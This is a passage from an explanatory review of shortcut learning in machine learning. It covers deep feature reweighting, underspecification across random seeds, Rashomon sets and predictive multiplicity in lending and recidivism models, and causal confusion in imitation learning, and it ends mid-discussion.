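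Other results suggest that scale can improve average accuracy more than it reduces errors caused by the background. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in front of 20 kinds of background. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 misclassified 40.3% of the images and the much larger ViT-bigG misclassified 38.4%. But the background caused a slightly larger share of ViT-bigG's errors, so background-driven errors made up about 6.8% of all answers for both models.

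Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *SAGE* that CLIP's zero-shot average accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.4% with ViT-B/32 and 88.6% with the larger ViT-L/14, while worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 27.5% and 27.6%. The low worst-group accuracy may be partly because "waterbird" is an unusual word in captions, but that would not explain why only the average improved.

Different models also tend to have trouble with the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured the accuracy of 89 models on images with and without the usual spurious features. The accuracy gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Some of this agreement may arise because images without the usual features are harder in certain classes.

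Training on unusual combinations can help, but the benefit may be narrow. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the accuracy gap on new photographs of that kind fell from 10 points to 1. But on the generated images, accuracy depended on co-occurrence almost as much as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

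## Does a network that relies on a shortcut also learn the intended feature?

A network that relies on a shortcut often learns the intended feature too. Its inner layers can compute that feature, but the network still gives wrong answers because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Refitting the last layer can correct many of these errors with little compute, but only if the inner layers have learned the intended feature.

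### What the inner layers compute and what the last layer uses

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $h_1(x)$ to $h_d(x)$, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

$$f(x) = w_1 h_1(x) + \dots + w_d h_d(x) + b$$

Suppose a network's inner layers compute one number that is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another that is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 3 and $b = 0$, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The first number is still correct for this bird, and changing the second weight to 0 would correct the answer.

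Real networks can behave similarly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the bird matched the background. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst class, grey background |
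|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network had no training images of waterbirds on land, yet it classified birds on a grey background almost as well as the first network did. A network trained on Waterbirds also gave whole images scores close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the example above.

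### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this observation into a repair method, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Build a small group-balanced set from held-out data. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many from each other group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
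4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and record the numbers $h(x)$.
5. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

The penalty matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 examples, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

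| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages use the training proportions, under which the shortcut is usually right, so some loss is to be expected.

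Refitting the last layer works better with held-out examples than with the training data. On CelebA, refitting on a balanced subset of the training data gave a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7%. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) likewise found that the best results required held-out data.

The method also uses more information than ERM, because someone has to identify the spurious feature and label it in the held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated whether the balance of that data explains the gain. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, and trained ordinary networks on both sets together for comparison. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was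 better balanced than the training set. A last layer refitted at a given ratio did about as well on the worst group as a whole network trained at that ratio.

Some variants don't need group labels. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the first network assigned to the right class. If $\gamma$ is 4, an example with $p = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. Hill and colleagues argue that this is an indirect way of balancing the groups, since the examples the first network gets wrong come disproportionately from minority groups.

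### Where the core feature comes from

The networks in these experiments were pretrained. The image networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, before Waterbirds or CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the two stages separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting.

| Training of the inner layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
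| The task only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after refitting | 73.1% after refitting |

On Waterbirds, most of the refitted network's success came from pretraining. Without pretraining, it was barely better than chance on the worst group, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn bird features from. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that training on biased data teaches the core feature. CelebA, a much larger dataset, is better evidence because the network learned to recognize hair colour by training on the task itself, despite the shortcut.

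*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used refitting of the last layer to measure how well different networks represent the core feature. It first compared ERM with group DRO, which trains for the worst group. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Results on four other datasets were similar, so group DRO had mainly found better weights for the last layer.

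The choice of starting network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, and the relation was nearly linear. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. The best model on Waterbirds, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on an extended version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy.

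Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, did little to improve the features on most datasets, although it sometimes improved the original last layer. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had mixed effects. Blending pairs of images helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on satellite images, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer fell from 42% to 30%.

Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. After refitting, one large ConvNeXt scored 94.3% when its inner layers had been trained on Waterbirds and 94.0% when they had not. Many of the dataset's bird species were already classes in the model's pretraining data.

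### When the shortcut is almost never wrong

Training puts less pressure on a network to learn the core feature if the shortcut has few exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch to sort coloured handwritten digits into five classes, with colour as the shortcut.

| Training digits in the colour of their class | Worst group before refitting | After refitting |
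|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the colour correlation scored 94.5%. The last two networks failed completely on the worst group, yet their inner layers carried a lot of information about the digit's shape. That doesn't prove they had learned to recognize digits, because even random filters preserve some of an image's shape.

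Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control on another dataset, Shah and colleagues' pictures with a digit on top as the shortcut and a car or truck below as the core feature. They also made easier versions with a second digit or a piece of clothing below. They trained the control network only on the top digits, so it could not have learned anything specific to the lower half. After refitting on whole pictures, it still told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and cars from trucks with 61.4%.

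When the top digit indicated the correct label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, networks trained on whole pictures beat this control in every version. When it always did, they beat the control only in the version with a second digit, by 99% to 92%. On clothing and vehicles they did about as well as the control, so there is no sign that they learned the core feature during training.

This agrees with the theory. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a shortcut can suppress a core feature when exceptions become vanishingly rare. They note that deep feature reweighting assumes the network has learned both features, and that nobody has yet justified this theoretically. In their simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually formed separate groups of neurons for the two features, which is the easiest case for refitting. Hermann and colleagues cite experiments from 2020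 in which networks favoured one of two equally predictive features even in their inner layers, usually the one that was easier to decode before training.

### Why decoding a feature does not show that the model uses it

Researchers often look for a feature inside a network by training a linear probe on $h(x)$. A successful probe shows that some set of weights can extract the feature, but the network's own last layer may have quite different weights. For example, a probe could recover the digit from the coloured-digit networks even though their answers followed the colour.

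Deep feature reweighting also shows that decoding a shortcut from a network's features doesn't establish how much the network relies on it. Izmailov and colleagues decoded the background from a Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Refitting the last layer changes the network's reliance on the background but leaves the features $h(x)$ unchanged, so the same probe would give the same result before and after the repair.

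To measure use, researchers have to change a feature in the input and see how much the output changes. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with pictures that had a digit in one half and a photographed object in the other. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and compared the effects:

$$\text{core share} = \frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spurious}}}$$

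Replacing the object changes the output by $E_{\text{core}}$, and replacing the digit changes it by $E_{\text{spurious}}$. Averaged over many pictures, the core share was 69.9% for an ordinary network and 81.6% after deep feature reweighting. It was 95.6% for a network trained on pictures whose digits carried no information about the label, so reweighting removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

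Chew and Wang attribute the rest to mixed features. In many convolutional networks, each number in $h(x)$ is an average over all positions in the image, so it can combine a response to the digit with a response to the object. In the Waterbirds example, if the last layer received only the sum of the bird number and the background number, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water would both give 0, and no choice of weight could separate them.

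Chew and Wang replaced the plain average over positions with a small module that learns which positions to emphasize, and trained the module and the last layer together on the balanced set. The core share rose to 95.2%, but accuracy on the minority groups rose only from 75.6% to 79.0%. Much of the remaining error therefore had some other cause, such as poor recognition of the objects. The module also depends on the two features being in different places. On coloured digits, where they overlap completely, it did no better than ordinary refitting.

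Worst-group accuracy can also be misleading about which features a network uses. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

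Most of this change seems to come from the network answering "malignant" more often, because the average of the two accuracies rose by only 2.4 points. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images but half of the balanced set, which would produce such a shift. The original network also did no worse on malignant lesions after Le and colleagues pasted patches into the images, so there is little evidence that patches had been causing its errors on those lesions. The refitted network may still respond to patches. Le and colleagues found neurons with large weights that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, although they caution that their method for locating these responses may be inaccurate.

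### When refitting is not enough

Refitting only the last layer of a network reduces texture bias much less than training the whole network does. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a share of 81%. Evidently, the frozen layers represented shape in a form that a new last layer could use less well than the features learned by training the whole network.

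A network may also compute a useful feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the new classifier choose features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. A gain of 2.4 points on skin lesions was within the variation between runs. Most of the features the classifier chose came from the later layers, so early layers seem to hold little that the last one lacks, at least on these datasets.

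When the shortcut is known, refitting the last layer takes little enough compute to try first. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor, once they had computed the features. If accuracy on the worst group is still low, as on Waterbirds without pretraining, the balanced set used for refitting may be too small or the features may be inadequate. Adding balanced examples can fix the first problem. Fixing the second requires changing the inner layers, for example by starting from a better pretrained network or by training on data with more exceptions to the shortcut.

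## Why do equally accurate models behave differently?

Two networks with the same architecture, training set and test score can still give different answers when conditions change. Sometimes they differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes their initial parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute many failures of deployed models to underspecification, which means that the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently under new conditions. Developers can't determine which of these models they have by testing on data from the training distribution.

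### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best in-distribution predictor has to use the spurious feature. They cite a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and may have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph. The best model that ignored the ink would therefore score lower on the in-distribution test than the best model that used it.

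Waterbirds contains no such conflict, since a network could ignore the background and still classify every image correctly. Making a model ignore the background therefore need not lower its in-distribution score, whereas making it ignore the ink must.

If a failure is purely structural, every copy of a model should fail in much the same way, so it is evidence of underspecification when copies that differ only in their random seed fail to different degrees. Uniform failure is harder to interpret, because training may produce models that rely on the same simple feature every time, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

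### One set of case counts, two epidemics

Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who are susceptible, $I$ who are infected and $R$ who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

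Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts fix this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The following two diseases would produce almost the same early counts:

| | $\beta = 0.2$, $D = 10$ | $\beta = 0.6$, $D = 2$ |
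|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day, $\beta - 1/D$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reproduction number, $\beta D$ | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 31% |

The reproduction number, $\beta D$, is how many people each infected person infects at the start. It determines the share of people eventually infected, $z$, through the equation $z = 1 - e^{-\beta D z}$. In both cases infections double about every seven days at first, but one epidemic eventually infects more than twice as many people as the other.

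D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the SIR model, so wrong equations could not cause errors in their forecasts. They then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early infections by gradient descent. The result depended on the starting value of $D$, and two solutions that matched the observations equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would, because it measures $D$ directly.

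### Retraining with a new seed

To look for underspecification in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Train several copies of a model on the same data, changing only the random seed or another detail that should not matter.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal in-distribution scores.
3. Run stress tests, which are evaluations built to reveal a specific behaviour that the in-distribution test cannot show. A stress test may compare subgroups, use shifted data, or change one thing in an input to see whether the answer changes.
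4. Check whether the copies differ by more than sampling noise would explain, and whether their in-distribution scores predict the differences.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They then stress-tested the models on ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

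| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds had a spread in accuracy over twenty times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which copies would do best. But this spread was small compared with the average loss of 56 points, and a better seed would have recovered only a few of them. The rest of the loss could be structural, or it could come from a tendency that all the copies share. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models, so their method underestimates underspecification.

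On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. Most of this increase reflects the higher error rate on ObjectNet, since the disagreement rate was about two thirds of the error rate on both tests.

The medical evidence is stronger for eye disease than for skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images (p = 0.007 in a test that allowed for the smaller sample). Two of the copies estimated risk about equally well for every familiar camera but differed clearly on the new one. Among ten networks for skin conditions, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of four skin types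 (p = 0.03), and with four tests, that result could also be due to chance.

Another experiment used 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between networks widened. When two networks differed only in their random seed, the shift mostly changed their decisions for different patients. A network trained without the time stamps did equally well in-distribution, so models did not need them to perform well there.

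Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants. They are underspecified because neighbouring variants often occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants, with one from each cluster of related variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, who resembled the training population, but varied far more on other participants. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better on the British participants but no better on the others.

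In a language experiment, researchers pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers compared each model's similarity rating for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for the same pair with "a man" in place of "a woman". They then correlated the difference for each profession with the percentage of women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all of them did about equally well on the task. On a second task, finding what a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. High accuracy therefore did not require strong gender associations. The pretraining seed also affected these associations, so a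 model fine-tuned from a published one may inherit some of them.

Reliance on shortcuts also varied among natural language inference models. The 100 models trained on MultiNLI all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on its matched test set, but those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that passes one may fail another.

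### The Rashomon set

Statisticians had noticed the same problem in much smaller models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. An analyst who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each model suggests a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

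The Rashomon set collects all such models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a margin $\theta$:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{set}}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the model's average loss on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model is wrong on 20% of examples and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define the set relative to a reference model fixed in advance instead of the best one in the sample. They use the set to find out how heavily different good models rely on a given variable.

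The Rashomon set depends on the data, the class of models and the loss, but not on the training algorithm, so it can include models that gradient descent would never find. Underspecification concerns the models that a particular training procedure could return.

### How many people does the choice of model affect?

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study what the Rashomon effect means for individuals. They propose two measures, both of which compare a baseline model $h_0$ with the other models in its Rashomon set $S_\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin of error:

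$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different answer. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer switched to a single competing model.

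Suppose a lender tests three models on ten past applicants. All three are right about six of them, and the table shows the other four.

| Applicant | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repaid | approve | reject | approve |
| Ben | repaid | reject | approve | reject |
| Carla | defaulted | approve | approve | reject |
| Dev | defaulted | reject | reject | approve |

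Each model makes two mistakes on the ten applicants, so each has an accuracy of 80%. Models A and B disagree about Ana and Ben, and models A and C disagree about Carla and Dev. With A as the baseline, discrepancy is 20% because switching to either B or C changes two of the ten answers. Ambiguity is 40% because four of the ten applicants would get a different answer from B or C.

In a task with two answers, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most $2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$, where $\hat{R}(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate and $\epsilon$ is the additional error allowed in the other model. Ambiguity can exceed this bound because it counts disagreements with many models. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points in which four linear classifiers are each right 75% of the time. Any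 two of them disagree on half the points, and every point gets conflicting answers from some pair.

They also measured both quantities for linear models that predict whether people will be rearrested. On the COMPAS dataset, which the news organization ProPublica assembled to investigate a commercial risk tool, the baseline model was wrong for 32.7% of people in the training data. Among all linear models within one percentage point of that error, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

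These figures describe a worst case. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues searched, for each person, for the most accurate model that would change that person's answer, and a developer might never have considered such a model. When they trained 1,100 linear models with an ordinary software package, ambiguity on COMPAS was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also argues that arbitrariness may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can agree about most people. In the loan example, the choice of model affects 40% of applicants, but any two of the three models agree, on average, about 73% of all applicants.

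For neural networks, even the worst case can't be found in practice. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, note that searching the whole set is infeasible, so they use a sample of 100 models. A sample can only underestimate the full set's ambiguity. Many applications use risk scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For these, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, count the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

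### Are the decisions arbitrary?

If the lender uses model B, Ana can ask why it rejected her when an equally accurate model would have approved her. Accuracy alone can't justify the lender's choice of model, so the lender needs another reason. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls this a loss of justifiability. Accuracy had seemed sufficient because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate.

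One reply, which Black and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Pauline Kim, is that nobody is entitled to a particular model, so Ana has no stronger claim to model A than Ben has to model B. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a serious wrong only when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm. If different lenders use different models, Ana can apply elsewhere. Multiplicity then helps her, because lenders who each look for the most accurate model may still choose different ones.

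These replies weaken Ana's claim to an approval, but they don't justify letting the lender choose carelessly. Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary selection, which happens without thought, from random selection, which is deliberate. A lottery between equally strong applicants can be fair, but a lender that didn't know it had a choice hasn't held a lottery.

Developers also don't control all of the arbitrariness. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) examines the part that comes from the data. Even if a lender keeps its training procedure exactly the same, a slightly different sample of past borrowers could have produced a model that approved Ana. A person may also read the model's score before making the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether different scores change that person's decision.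 It randomly assigns college admissions reviewers to see the score from one of two equally accurate models.

### Choosing a simpler or fairer model

Having many equally accurate models can be useful, because a simple one may be among them. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO on which seven kinds of model predicted loan default with 69.7% to 73.8% accuracy, with margins of error of about two points. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints scored about 72%. The models also relied on different information. Scrambling one credit-risk score raised the loss of a set of boosted trees by 18%, but raised that of a simple additive model by only 1%.

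Rudin and colleagues think this is common with tabular data about uncertain outcomes. They use a geometric argument to show that simple models exist. Suppose every complex model has a simpler one within a certain distance that gives nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate regions with that radius, each region must contain a simpler model. Noise helps make the set large. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, complex models overfit, so developers restrict themselves to simpler classes, and a larger share of the models in those classes comes close to the best score.

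Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's Rashomon effect undermines this conclusion. Breiman's results are consistent with each view being right for different problems. Replacing a single decision tree with a forest of trees cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognizing letters, where the right answer is usually clear, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Rudin and colleagues accept that the Rashomon set of about equally accurate models can be very small if a complicated rule determines the labels without noise. Their case for simple models is therefore much stronger for predicting loan defaults than for recognizing birds.

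A developer can also look for a fairer model. Black and colleagues connect this with American lending law, under which a lender can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group if a less harmful practice would meet its business need equally well. An equally accurate model with smaller disparities might be such an alternative. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for one.

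Multiplicity can also help a developer hide discrimination. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that made the same prediction on every data point, although one appeared to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A lender could stop using gender and keep the same outcomes. Black and colleagues therefore recommend that developers specify the outcomes they want instead of assuming that removing a feature will produce them.

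When a fairer model appears to lose no accuracy, that result applies only to the data it was tested on. A developer who compares hundreds of models on one test set may pick one whose fairness there is partly luck, so the choice needs checking on fresh data. Even a real improvement may not carry over to new conditions, as Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays from other hospitals.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain and Creel, 2025) argues that when there are more qualified candidates than places, many ways to allocate the places are equally useful, but the Rashomon set may not reflect them all. Existing methods sample the set imperfectly, and decision-makers usually select the people with the lowest predicted risk. Structural biases can also cause every good model to rate some qualified people as risky, and searching the set will not help those people.

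### Voting and deliberate selection

Breiman's remedy was to combine many models, which can make predictions more stable and more accurate. Black and colleagues suggest a majority vote where consistency matters most, as in government decisions. They also see a case for private lenders each choosing a model at random, so that a single model doesn't lead every lender to reject the same people. In the loan example, a majority vote gives the same answers as model A, so Ana gets her loan and Ben doesn't, although he would have repaid it. The lender can now explain its procedure, but Ben can still point to an equally accurate model that would have approved him.

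Disagreement between models can also be a warning. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of clinical prediction based on 1,500 trained models, proposes automating the cases on which models agree and sending the others to experts. This helps with cases that the data leave uncertain, but not with a shortcut that all the models share, because they would agree on the wrong answer. D'Amour and colleagues also caution that if some models generalize badly, averaging them all may do worse on a stress test than using one carefully chosen model.

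The 2025 study also found that larger models disagreed less when their extra capacity improved accuracy. Black and colleagues had predicted that multiplicity would often grow with complexity, because complex models are more sensitive to details of training. Both can be true, because fewer errors lower the limit on how much two models can disagree, while complex models may come closer to that limit. The BiT copies disagreed on only 6.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 16.0% for ResNet-50, though they had also started from the same pretrained network.

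The alternative to voting is to add requirements until fewer models qualify. Black and colleagues give the example of a lender that requires over 95% accuracy, uses only recent banking activity, and approves creditworthy people at nearly equal rates across groups. Such rules give Ana a reason for the choice of model, but they usually leave more than one model to choose from. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models for equal accuracy across racial groups, 102 competing models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that extra requirements did not simply resolve the problem in image classification either. To rule out models that fail under distribution shift, the requirements have to include stress tests that match the intended use, because more in-distribution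 tests can't tell the models apart.

With general-purpose language models, the wording of the prompt is another arbitrary choice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, lists "prompt multiplicity" among the topics that need closer study, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) discusses it in relation to false statements by these models. The effect can be large. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, deleting one word from a problem reversed GPT-5.2's answers. A developer could make the answers more consistent by asking the same question in several ways and taking the most common answer, but this would not correct a shortcut that most of the wordings trigger.

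## Why do imitation learners mistake an effect of the action for its cause?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, to predict the expert's action from each observation. Developers can test the policy on held-out recordings, but on the road its own actions determine what it observes next, so a mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this is a covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs) and that the errors compound.

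According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected from the held-out test. This is a worst case, but shortcuts make bad cases more likely because a policy's observations often contain traces of its earlier actions.

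### The brake light

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the network can predict it well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may not start braking for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to predict braking from the road.

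The light is an effect of the previous action, and it predicts the next one because both have a common cause:

$$\text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \to \text{brake}_{t-1} \to \text{light}_t, \qquad \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \to \text{pedestrian}_t \to \text{brake}_t$$

The light does not cause the braking at time $t$, so switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, though most later papers call it causal confusion.

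They tested for it in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. The rewards of policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action played worse despite having lower held-out error.

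De Haan and colleagues added that cue deliberately, but they also reproduce figures from an experiment without a planted cue. In that experiment, Dequan Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions.

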